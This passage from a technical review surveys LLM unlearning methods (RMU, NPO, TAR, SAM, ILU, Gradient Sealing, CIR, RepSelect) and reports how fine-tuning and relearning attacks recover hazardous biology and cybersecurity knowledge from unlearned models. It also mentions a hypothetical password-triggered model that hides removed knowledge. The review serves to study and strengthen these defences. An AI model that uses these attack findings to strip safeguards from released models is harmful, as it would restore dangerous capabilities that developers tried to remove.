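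Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with a longer attack, up to 100 passes over T. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity. RMU reduced this to 28.7% and NPO to 23.9%, but the attack raised the scores to 54.6% and 57.1%, respectively. In biology, the RMU model's score recovered less, from 26.7% to 49.8% against an original 64.0%, but RMU had also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%. Newer methods that choose more carefully which representations to change kept the biology score below 30% after the attack. The held-out sets were small, about 41 questions for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so differences of a few points mean little.

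The random birthdays gave a different result. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answers stayed below 35%. Accuracy after the attack was therefore at most 35% for these two methods, close to the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger measured when they attacked a model that had never learned the birthdays. By this test, the two methods had removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attack had recovered the birthdays, but only because some names appeared twice with different dates. Deeb and Roger found the mistake because of a reviewer's question.

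They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* uses the term "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular examples, and describes removing facts about TOFU's invented authors as closer to this than to unlearning a broad concept. A result on one set of birthdays is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a method that erases newly taught facts will also erase what a model learned in pretraining.

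### Are the facts really independent?

If the facts in T help a model guess the facts in V, the test will indicate hidden knowledge where there is none. The original WMDP was unsuitable because it contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the same executable in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and many questions that test the same skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by keyword and the near-duplicates by text similarity. Their thresholds were so strict that most of the discarded questions probably didn't need to be removed.

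Training on some facts can help a model guess others, even when their subjects are unrelated. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some of the questions, and tested it on others about different people. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it couldn't have known any of the answers, but its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. The questions must contain regularities that help a model choose the right option without knowing the author.

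The proper control is to run the same attack on a model that never knew the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. For facts learned in pretraining, this would require an oracle model. Leakage may therefore account for some of the recovery on the other three sets, but probably not most of it, since accuracy returned close to its original level on three very different kinds of question.

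Feng and colleagues also found that measured recovery depends on how the test is scored. After fine-tuning on retained biology, unlearned models largely regained their accuracy on WMDP when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. They recovered less when it compared the probabilities of the answers' text, and NPO models recovered especially little. Deeb and Roger also used multiple-choice questions, so their recovery rates may depend on the scoring too.

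The need for independent facts also limits what the test can cover. Deeb and Roger point out that it would be hard to divide an ability such as coding into parts so that training on some doesn't improve the others. The test is therefore better suited to the facts a bioweapon or cyberattack depends on than to the skill of combining them.

### When a failed attack means little

Low accuracy on V doesn't prove removal, because fine-tuning may fail to recover knowledge the model still has. Roger warns that a model could pass the test just by resisting fine-tuning. As an extreme case, he imagines a model that appears to have forgotten hazardous material but recalls it when a prompt contains a password. The material is still in the weights, but if the model also resisted every attempt at fine-tuning, the test would count it as removed.

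The test needs to vary the fine-tuning, because a tester who tries only one recipe might credit a method with a removal it didn't achieve. Deeb and Roger varied it on a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. When they searched widely enough over learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, the attack reached the same accuracy as fine-tuning the original model. Tamper-resistant training such as TAR can also fail when the attacker switches from fine-tuning all the weights to training small added matrices.

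Deeb and Roger also checked whether their attack could recover knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while making the model keep other birthdays. The layers that had learned the birthdays didn't change, so the knowledge had to survive. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

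The attack may still miss facts that are suppressed separately. If each fact had its own suppressing mechanism in a different part of the network, recovering the facts in T would not recover those in V. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that after five topics were unlearned, fine-tuning on two of them recovered only 9 of 60 answers on the other three, even after 1,000 steps. The method may have removed the facts, or it may have suppressed each topic separately.

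### Layered Unlearning

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, set out to create several separate suppressing mechanisms, which they call inhibitors. Their hypothesis is that ordinary unlearning adds one inhibitor for the whole forget set, so an attacker who removes it with a few facts recovers all the others. Layered Unlearning divides the forget set into groups, or folds, and runs an existing unlearning method in stages. With three folds, A, B and C, it works like this:

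| Stage | Unlearn | Retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and the general retain set |
| 2 | A and B | C and the general retain set |
| 3 | A, B and C | The general retain set |

Stage 1 forces the model to suppress A without suppressing B or C, so the inhibitor has to be specific to A. Stage 2 adds an inhibitor that covers B and perhaps A. Fine-tuning on B should remove every inhibitor that affects B, but the one specific to A stays in place. B and C are less certain to stay suppressed after fine-tuning on A. If the later inhibitors cover several folds at once, fine-tuning on A removes them too, and B and C come back.

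Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with questions from WMDP. They fine-tuned the model on some folds, written as either multiple-choice questions or ordinary passages of text, and measured its accuracy on another fold. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, passages | Layered RMU, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
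| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| B and C | A | 43% | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

An attacker who had only questions from C recovered almost nothing about A, but one who had questions from A recovered more about C than the same attack did with ordinary RMU. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO, layering reduced recovery in both directions, by 2 to 14 points for attacks on a single fold.

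Fine-tuning on passages weakened the protection much more than fine-tuning on questions. In a version with four folds, fine-tuning on questions from the last three raised accuracy on the first to 31%, compared with 47% for ordinary RMU. With passages, the figures were 51% and 55%, so the gap shrank from 16 points to 4. The protection held up better on Years, where fine-tuning on passages covering B and C raised accuracy on A to only 32%, compared with 59% for ordinary RMU.

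These results fit the idea that layering hides knowledge in a more complicated way. If it had removed the facts in A, passages about other facts shouldn't have brought them back. Accuracy on A before any attack is also suspicious. It was 15%, well below the 25% that guessing gives, and a model that avoids the right answer must still have some information about what it is. (A habit of choosing one letter that happened to be seldom correct could produce the same score.)

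General ability fell only slightly, with MMLU accuracy dropping from 58% to 57% for layered RMU. The method takes more computation than ordinary unlearning, and every stage needs careful tuning. The model must also distinguish every pair of folds, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of folds. Qian and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model throughout, so the effect of model size is unknown.

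A real attacker would also probably have material from the first fold. Qian and colleagues assigned questions to folds at random, and someone who collects virology papers will probably find text relevant to every fold. The study's attacks were also fairly mild. They used a single learning rate, which was enough to break ordinary RMU and SimNPO, whereas Deeb and Roger tried six and searched even more widely against RepNoise. A better learning rate may therefore remove some of the protection that layering appeared to give.

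## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning: TAR, SAM and ILU

Layered Unlearning divides the suppression into parts so that one attack can't undo all of it. In other methods, the developer simulates fine-tuning during unlearning and adjusts the weights until the model still does badly on the forget set after the simulated fine-tuning.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write this aim as a min-max problem:

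minimise over θ: [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

θ is the weights the developer releases, δ is the attacker's change to them, and ρ is the largest change allowed. L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, so the attacker tries to raise it. The term in brackets is the highest value the attacker can reach, and the developer looks for weights that keep it low. L_retain protects other abilities, and λ sets its importance. The formula comes from adversarial training, in which researchers train image classifiers on the most damaging small distortions of their input, but here the attacker distorts the weights.

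Nobody can solve this exactly for a language model, because that would require finding the best possible attack again after every small change to the weights. Each method therefore replaces the maximum with a substitute that takes less compute, and its protection depends on how well that substitute represents a real attacker.

### TAR

The most literal substitute is a short fine-tuning run. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and suppressed hazardous knowledge with a method similar to RMU. This initial safeguard doesn't have to resist fine-tuning. They then ran 750 rounds of the following procedure:

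1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Test the attacked copy on hazardous text and calculate which changes to its weights would make it do worse.
3. Apply those changes to the original weights instead, together with changes that preserve performance on retained text.
4. Discard the copy.

In step 3, TAR treats the attack's effect on the weights as a fixed amount added to them. It uses this approximation because an exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much computation.

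The measure of failure in step 2 mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacked copy's prediction error, it learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising entropy worked better, which means spreading the copy's predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens. With that loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed throughout.

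The first version of the paper, from August 2024, claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It tested up to 28 attacks of as many as 5,000 steps. The average biology score on WMDP after these attacks was 31.3%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 57.7% for RMU. The final version, published in 2025, reduced the claim to hundreds of steps and reported somewhat weaker results:

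| WMDP subject | Undefended model | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Retained accuracy, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Each post-attack score is an average over 24 to 26 attacks. Retained accuracy is accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to each hazardous subject. TAR lowered it by 10.6 points on average, while RMU lowered it by about one point. TAR's drop may understate the damage, because the TAR model in Che and colleagues' comparison was bad at holding a conversation.

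TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, the version trained to keep refusing harmful requests complied with 63.9% of them, while the ordinary model complied with 72.5%.

### Running the same attacks again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined the released TAR model for biology and tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to representations of harmful text. They ran three of TAR's original fine-tuning attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples.

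The published TAR scores fell within the range of these repeats, so the original measurements were sound. But for each of the three attacks, the most successful of the five runs raised the biology score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original paper had reported two of these attacks as complete failures. RepNoise had a similar problem because its evaluation code presented the training data in a fixed order, so repeating an attack would always give the same result.

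Random variation between runs matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack worked 30% of the time, five attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of at least one success, but most published single runs would show the defence holding.

Qi and colleagues also found that the attacks became more reliable when they switched from TAR's own training code to a widely used library. Fine-tuning with slightly different settings, which the original evaluation had not covered, recovered most of the biology score every time.

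The likely reason is instability early in fine-tuning. At the start of some attacks, the TAR model's gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, became extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model as a whole. If so, low scores after these attacks came from that damage rather than from a lack of hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning that avoided the early instability proceeded smoothly.

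Other results suggest that the knowledge was still there. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its retain set, which contains none of the unlearned material, restored most of its biology score. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. An earlier release of the TAR model scored about 25% on the standard biology test but over 45% when the questions came in the model's usual chat format and graders read the full answers. The newer release no longer had this weakness, but it had become overly cautious about harmless biology questions. These results fit Roger's warning that a model can pass the held-out facts test just by resisting fine-tuning.

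Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results over attacks. Of the 28 attacks in TAR's original biology evaluation, 20 were variants of one method on one dataset, and only two were of the most effective kind. Suppose those two attacks defeated a safeguard completely, giving a score of 70%, while each of the other 26 gave a score of 28%. The average would be 31%, which looks like a success, but any attacker who knew about the two effective attacks could still reach 70%.

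They conclude that developers should state which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand and test it as hard as possible within those limits. They compare this to how burglary-resistant safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Testing a language model's safeguard this way would include repeating runs, designing attacks against the particular defence, and reporting the worst result as well as the average. They accept that a safeguard meant to withstand only a narrow set of modifications may still be worth having, for instance if it stops ordinary users from removing protections by accident.

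### Why resistance to simulated attacks may not carry over

Adversarial training rewards any change to the weights that makes the simulated attacks fail. Such a change could remove the knowledge, which would work against other attacks too, but it could also destabilise the first few steps of fine-tuning or suppress the knowledge in a way that these particular attacks do not disturb. The loss is the same in each case, so the training does not favour removal. Removal is probably harder to reach, because pretraining built the knowledge into the whole network and adversarial training begins from a model that only suppresses it.

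The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the developer, who must finalise the weights before release. The attacker can then study the weights, read the paper that describes the defence, and try one variation after another. Tamirisa and colleagues repaired a known weakness by adding the relevant attack to the training, but this covers only attacks that somebody has already found. Qi and colleagues point out a discouraging precedent in image classification, where leading conferences published many defences that failed once other researchers made small adaptations to the attacks.

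A larger set of simulated attacks should still help, and could eventually make the remaining successful attacks rare or expensive. But as long as the knowledge is in the weights, another attack could recover it. This is why Shankar and colleagues regard true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge.

### SAM: unlearning in flat regions

TAR is slow because each of its attacks takes 64 steps. Fan and colleagues replace each attack with a single step, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing technique for helping models perform better on new data.

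One can picture L_forget as the height of a landscape in which every position is a setting of the weights. Ordinary unlearning looks for a low point. That point may lie at the bottom of a narrow pit, where a small change to the weights brings the forgotten ability back. SAM looks for a low point with flat ground around it. At each training step, it finds the direction in which L_forget climbs most steeply and moves the weights a distance ρ that way. It calculates there how to lower the loss, then applies that update to the original weights. For small ρ, this amounts to minimising

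L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

where the second factor, the length of the gradient, measures how steep the ground is at θ. As an invented example, take ρ = 0.01 and two candidate models. One has a forget loss of 0.10 and a steepness of 20, and the other has a loss of 0.12 and a steepness of 2. Ordinary unlearning prefers the first. SAM scores them at 0.30 and 0.14, and so prefers the second.

Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO, the method that makes hazardous answers less probable, and tested the combination on Zephyr-7B. They attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on small numbers of passages from the forget set, then measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The original model, before unlearning, scores about 64%.

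| Attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 passages, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 passages, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 passages, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 passages, three passes | 63% | 41% |

SAM's advantage over plain NPO shrank from 13 points to 8 as the attacker's data grew from 20 passages to 60. With SAM, new passages also did more damage than repeated ones. Training once on 60 passages takes the same number of steps as training three times on 20, and both brought plain NPO to 63%, but the model with SAM reached 55% with the 60 passages and only 41% with the repeated 20. An attacker who seriously wanted the capability would have far more than 60 passages.

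These models had also lost a good deal of general ability before any attack. The MMLU score fell from about 58% in the original model to 44% with NPO and 42% with SAM, so most of the loss came from NPO.

The protected region is tiny. Fan and colleagues set its radius, ρ, to 0.01, and if that distance were spread evenly over seven billion weights, each would move by about a ten-millionth. An ordinary fine-tuning step usually moves a model much further. The min-max formula therefore gives no guarantee against these attacks, and SAM's benefit must come from the loss staying fairly flat beyond the region it was trained on. Enlarging the region is not a simple fix, because with ρ at 0.1 the perturbations interfered with the unlearning.

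Four other ways of smoothing the loss, such as adding random noise to the weights or averaging them over training, also helped, though they did less well than SAM against 60 passages, at 57% to 60%. SAM also improved RMU's resistance and protected NPO against an automated search for adversarial prompts, which suggests that flatness does more than block one kind of fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues later used SAM as a baseline for UNDO, which trains a second model to imitate the unlearned one.

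### ILU: keeping unrelated fine-tuning from undoing the work

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model do so for harmless tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or classifying news, but they may restore hazardous knowledge without intending to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) for this case in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*.

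They borrowed from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for finding a model that suits several training environments at once, so that none of them gives a reason to change it. ILU treats a fine-tuning dataset D as such an environment and adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss:

L = L_unlearn(θ) + λ · ( d/dw of the loss on D, with the model's output multiplied by w, at w = 1 )²

The number w is used only to test whether scaling the model's output scores up or down would reduce its loss on D. If the model is overconfident on D, scaling the scores down would reduce the loss, so the derivative at w = 1 is not zero and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero when neither a small increase nor a small decrease in w would help. The aim is to make fine-tuning on D change the model less. But w tests only one kind of change, and fine-tuning can make billions of others, so a penalty of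 zero is far from a guarantee that the weights will not change.

Wang and colleagues used only one dataset for the ILU penalty, GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B models on six tasks, including news classification, sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, until performance on the task stopped improving. The RMU model's WMDP accuracy averaged 58% during this fine-tuning, not far below the original model's 63%. With ILU added, it averaged 35%, up from 32% before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same with and without ILU, at 82%, so users could still adapt the model. ILU helped NPO less, lowering its average WMDP accuracy from 53% to 44%.

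Adding more datasets to the penalty didn't help, possibly because the unlearning then had to satisfy several constraints at once. Using the forget set as D worked less well than using GSM8K, which makes sense because the penalty then pushes the model to fit the text it is meant to forget.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by comparing the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning changed the model's weights. After NPO, the cosine between the two directions was −0.41, where −1 would be an exact reversal, so fine-tuning partly reversed the changes made by unlearning. After NPO with ILU, the cosine was 0.09, so the two directions were almost at right angles and fine-tuning changed the weights without reversing those changes.

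They also compared ILU with TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores below are averages over the same six tasks.

| Method | WMDP accuracy during fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 71% | 62.4% | – |
| NPO | 39% | 56.8% | 15 minutes |
| TAR | 30% | 58.6% | 7,442 minutes |
| NPO with ILU | 30% | 57.7% | 118 minutes |

ILU matched TAR in about two hours instead of five days. However, plain NPO took only 15 minutes and already held the score to 39%, so these six tasks weren't a severe test. None of them involves biology, and Qi and colleagues undid TAR by fine-tuning on retained biology text.

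SAM withstood a deliberate attack better than ILU did. After one pass of fine-tuning on 60 passages from the forget set, the score rose from 32% to 64% with plain RMU, from 32% to 46% with RMU and ILU, and from 34% to 40% with RMU and SAM. Wang and colleagues attribute SAM's advantage to the fact that it prepares the model directly for such attacks, while ILU prepares it for fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, where ILU tended to do better.

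SAM's results differ between the two studies, even though both used the same base model and number of passages. After the attack, NPO with SAM scored 55% in Fan and colleagues' study but 46% in this one. The unlearning was weaker in this study, leaving a score of 44% before the attack instead of 26%, so SAM had less unlearning to preserve.

### Gradient Sealing

All these methods start with a model that has the unwanted knowledge. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues also try to stop a model from learning something it has never known. If that worked, it would stop attackers from teaching a removed capability from scratch.

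The method acts on gates, small units in each layer that control how much of a signal passes through. A gate computes a number u from the incoming activations and applies the SiLU function to it, which gives an output close to zero when u is strongly negative. During training, the slope of SiLU multiplies the gradient that reaches the gate's weights. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 and about 0.012 in size at u = −6, so the same training text produces a gradient roughly forty times smaller at u = −6.

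To choose which gates to suppress, Li, Wang and colleagues briefly fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and record which gates' values of u rise. They then return to the original weights and train the model to suppress forbidden answers, preserve ordinary ability, and keep u for the chosen gates below a negative threshold τ. The loss for the last aim is the average of max(0, u − τ)². This method avoids both TAR's repeated simulated attacks and the heavy computation needed to penalise gradients directly.

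The measured effect is weaker than the word "sealing" suggests. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average slope at the chosen gates fell by about 24% on the defender's text and 23% on the attacker's, and the attack partly reversed this drop. Common training algorithms also adjust each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, which could cancel some of the benefit.

The main test used TOFU's invented authors. The models had learned about 180 authors, and the attacker fine-tuned them on facts about 20 others. The table shows extraction strength after five passes. Extraction strength measures how much of the exact answer a model can reproduce.

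| Model | No defence | Defender had different facts about the same authors | Defender had the attacker's exact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

The middle column is the realistic case, since a developer won't have the attacker's files. In that case, the method helped the smallest model in each family most and gave the 9-billion-parameter model no protection at this point in the attack. The models differed in more than size, because the attack's learning rate was set separately for each one and the attack on the largest was far more effective even without a defence. Knowing the attacker's exact data halved the largest model's score after five passes, but the model still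 scored as high as 96% during the attack while keeping 90% of its ordinary ability.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested removing existing knowledge, using Zephyr-7B and WMDP. They first adjusted each defended model to keep at least 95% of its general ability, then fine-tuned it on hazardous documents that the defender had not used. Late in the biology attack, Gradient Sealing had the lowest (best) score, 34.1%, about nine questions below plain RMU at 34.8%. Plain NPO scored 36.4%, which was better than the two methods designed for robustness, NPO with SAM (38.5%) and ILU (40.0%).

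This attack was probably weak. It barely affected RMU, which Łucki and colleagues had undone with ten passages of unrelated biology, so Gradient Sealing's lead is little evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker. The results for SAM and ILU are more informative. Their advantage in earlier tests disappeared when another group changed the attack and required all the models to keep similar general ability.

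Gradient Sealing still needs a sample of whatever the developer wants to forbid. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, consider this unrealistic because a developer can't foresee every use of a released model. They instead train only 70% of the weights during pretraining and keep secret which ones, so that a user who fine-tunes all the weights disturbs the model. In a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this reduced accuracy after fine-tuning on sentiment analysis from 83% to 76%. Fine-tuning still raised the model's accuracy by 25 points, and the method hinders harmless uses as much as harmful ones.

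## Choosing which weights and representations to change: CIR and related methods

TAR, SAM and ILU change the objective of unlearning but don't restrict which parts of the network training alters. Another group of methods is based on the hypothesis that unlearning is fragile because training alters the wrong parts. According to this hypothesis, standard unlearning mostly damages representations (patterns of activations) that hazardous text shares with ordinary text. An attacker's fine-tuning data activates these shared representations even when it contains none of the forgotten facts, so fine-tuning repairs the representations and the facts come back. This would explain why ten passages of general biology were enough to undo RMU. It also suggests changing only what is specific to the unwanted facts.

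### Why unlearning one fact damages others

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) uses the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" to illustrate the problem. Training can make "Paris" less probable by weakening its link to France, but also by weakening what the model has learned about the word "capital". Sondej and Yang calculated the weight changes that unlearning this sentence would cause, compared them with the changes for other sentences, and found that they would also unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

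The arithmetic of a weight update shows why. A layer multiplies its incoming activations, a, by a matrix of weights, W. One training step on that input changes the weights by

ΔW = −η · g · aᵀ

where g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output and η is the step size. For some other input with activations b, the layer's output then changes by −η · g · (a·b). The side effect therefore grows with a·b, the overlap between the two sets of activations.

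Suppose activations consisted of three numbers, one for what sentences about capitals share, one for France and one for Spain. The Paris sentence might be (10, 1, 0) and the Madrid sentence (10, 0, 1). An update computed from the Paris sentence affects the Paris and Madrid sentences in proportion to 101 and 100. If the developer sets the shared number to zero before computing the update, these effects fall to 1 and 0. The update no longer affects the Madrid sentence, but it needs a larger step size to have the same effect on the Paris sentence.

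To test how this damage relates to whether fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy on WMDP questions when its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning and finally attacked the model by fine-tuning. The attack could usually reverse the forgetting achieved after the 0.1% mark, but it never raised accuracy above the recorded level. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or data. Still, the result could explain the near-total recovery that Deeb and Roger saw, since their unlearned models could lose up to 5% on retained material.

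### How CIR works

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) treats any direction common to many texts as irrelevant to a particular fact. It changes only the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer where models are thought to store most facts.

1. Another language model writes three short sentences stating each unwanted fact, with as little harmless context as possible.
2. CIR runs these sentences through the model and records the activations entering each MLP block and the gradients arriving at its output.
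3. It computes the average activation and the 24 directions along which the activations vary most, known as principal components. It does the same for the gradients, with 36 components.
4. For each of these directions v, taken as a vector of length 1, it replaces every activation a with a − (a·v)v, which removes the part of a that lies along v. It filters the gradients in the same way.
5. It computes the weight update from what is left.
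6. After each pass through the sentences, it recomputes the directions, because they drift as the model changes.

The common directions could come from any text, but the forget sentences worked best. Using them also saves computation, since the same passes through the model can be used to find the common directions and to unlearn.

The unlearning loss, called MLP breaking, penalises a block's output for pointing the same way as it did in the original model. It is proportional to max(0, h_new·h_old), so it reaches zero once the two outputs are at right angles. RMU instead pushes activations towards a large random vector. Alongside MLP breaking, a second loss keeps activations on retained text close to their original values, and training stops when the loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

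CIR takes little compute. On a single A100 GPU, unlearning took about 2.2 seconds per fact for 112 biology facts and 1.2 seconds per fact for 165 cybersecurity facts.

### What survived the attack

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with the held-out facts test, fine-tuning on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and testing on the other 20%. They report that CIR reduced accuracy after the fine-tuning attack 80 times as much as the best earlier method in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. The ratios are this large partly because the earlier methods barely lowered accuracy. When those methods had to stop at the same 0.1% limit as CIR, none lowered accuracy by more than one point, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for those methods to 3%.

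Xiao and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same base model and a similar attack, and added their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). Each cell below gives accuracy before and after the attack, except in the last column, which gives MMLU accuracy after unlearning cybersecurity and after unlearning biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
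| RMU with CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 27.9% → 47.6% | 64.1%, 63.7% |
| MLP breaking alone | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8%, 58.7% |
| MLP breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4%, 60.3% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0%, 64.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3%, 64.9% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7%, 64.5% |

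Adding CIR's filter to RMU improved its resistance to the attack only slightly, and the MLP-breaking loss had little effect without the filter. The two together kept the biology score within five points of random guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. No method in the earlier sections allowed so little recovery on this test while doing so little damage.

More of the cybersecurity knowledge seemed to return, though some of this apparent recovery may reflect better guessing. In Sondej and Yang's test, the correct answer was the longest of the four options in about half of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which the attack raised accuracy. Fine-tuning on the other facts could have taught the model to favour long answers.

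### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by measuring how unlearning and a subsequent attack affected individual directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. They sorted the principal components of the model's activations on the forget set by variance. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor components.

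Their theoretical analysis, which approximates training as linear, gives the share of the change along component k that an attack of T steps reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. If an attack is long enough that c · σ_k² · T equals 3 for a dominant component, it reverses 95% of the change along that component. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, this product is 0.03, so the same attack reverses only 3% of the change, and reversing 95% would take a hundred times as many steps.

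Taken alone, this formula implies that an attacker with enough compute recovers everything. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice minor components would stay hard to recover, because they encode details specific to single examples. Training on other examples changes these components in inconsistent directions, so the changes average out. This protects a fact only from attackers who don't have text stating it.

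MCU applies this idea to the loss. It removes the dominant components from the activations before comparing them with their target, so only changes along minor components reduce the loss. CIR instead filters the weight update after computing the loss, and the two can be combined. In the table, MCU contributed little without CIR. Added to CIR, it lowered the score after the attack by about six points in cybersecurity and three in biology, where three points is roughly one question. SAM helped only modestly on its own but did better than MCU in cybersecurity when added to CIR. Most of the protection therefore comes from CIR and its loss.

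The combination also worked on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with scores between 24% and 36% after the attack. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed against these methods, which trains the model's activations to match those of the original model. It recovered no more cybersecurity knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning did.

### From facts to tendencies

CIR assumes that common directions are irrelevant. This suits facts, since any given fact rarely appears in text, but it suits tendencies such as deceptiveness less well, since their representations may occur in a great deal of text. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) tries to extend the approach to two tendencies, flattering users and describing cruelty to animals. The method first trains a temporary LoRA adapter to bring out the unwanted behaviour. It then computes a single update for the whole forget set, shrinks that update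 along its 512 strongest directions, and applies it once.

The strongest common directions for hazardous biology corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while weak ones responded to details of particular experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, 34% of a simulated attacker's weight change within the directions analysed was in the 50 strongest. The share was 33% to 41% for four older unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. The similar shares for the attacker and the older methods are good evidence that ordinary unlearning and fine-tuning attacks change the same parts of the model.

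RepSelect's removal of biology facts largely withstood fine-tuning. The average probability per token that Llama gave to correct answers fell from 0.160 to 0.017, and ten passes of fine-tuning on other facts raised the probability only to 0.033. An attacker who knew the method and trained only along the directions it had changed recovered less, reaching 0.023.

For cruelty to animals, however, unlearning lowered the probability of harmful responses from 0.156 to 0.128, and the attack then raised it to 0.178, above its starting value. This was still about 13% lower than after the same attack on a model without unlearning. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% reduction per token leaves only 0.1% of the original probability for a 50-token answer. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can describe cruelty in many others.

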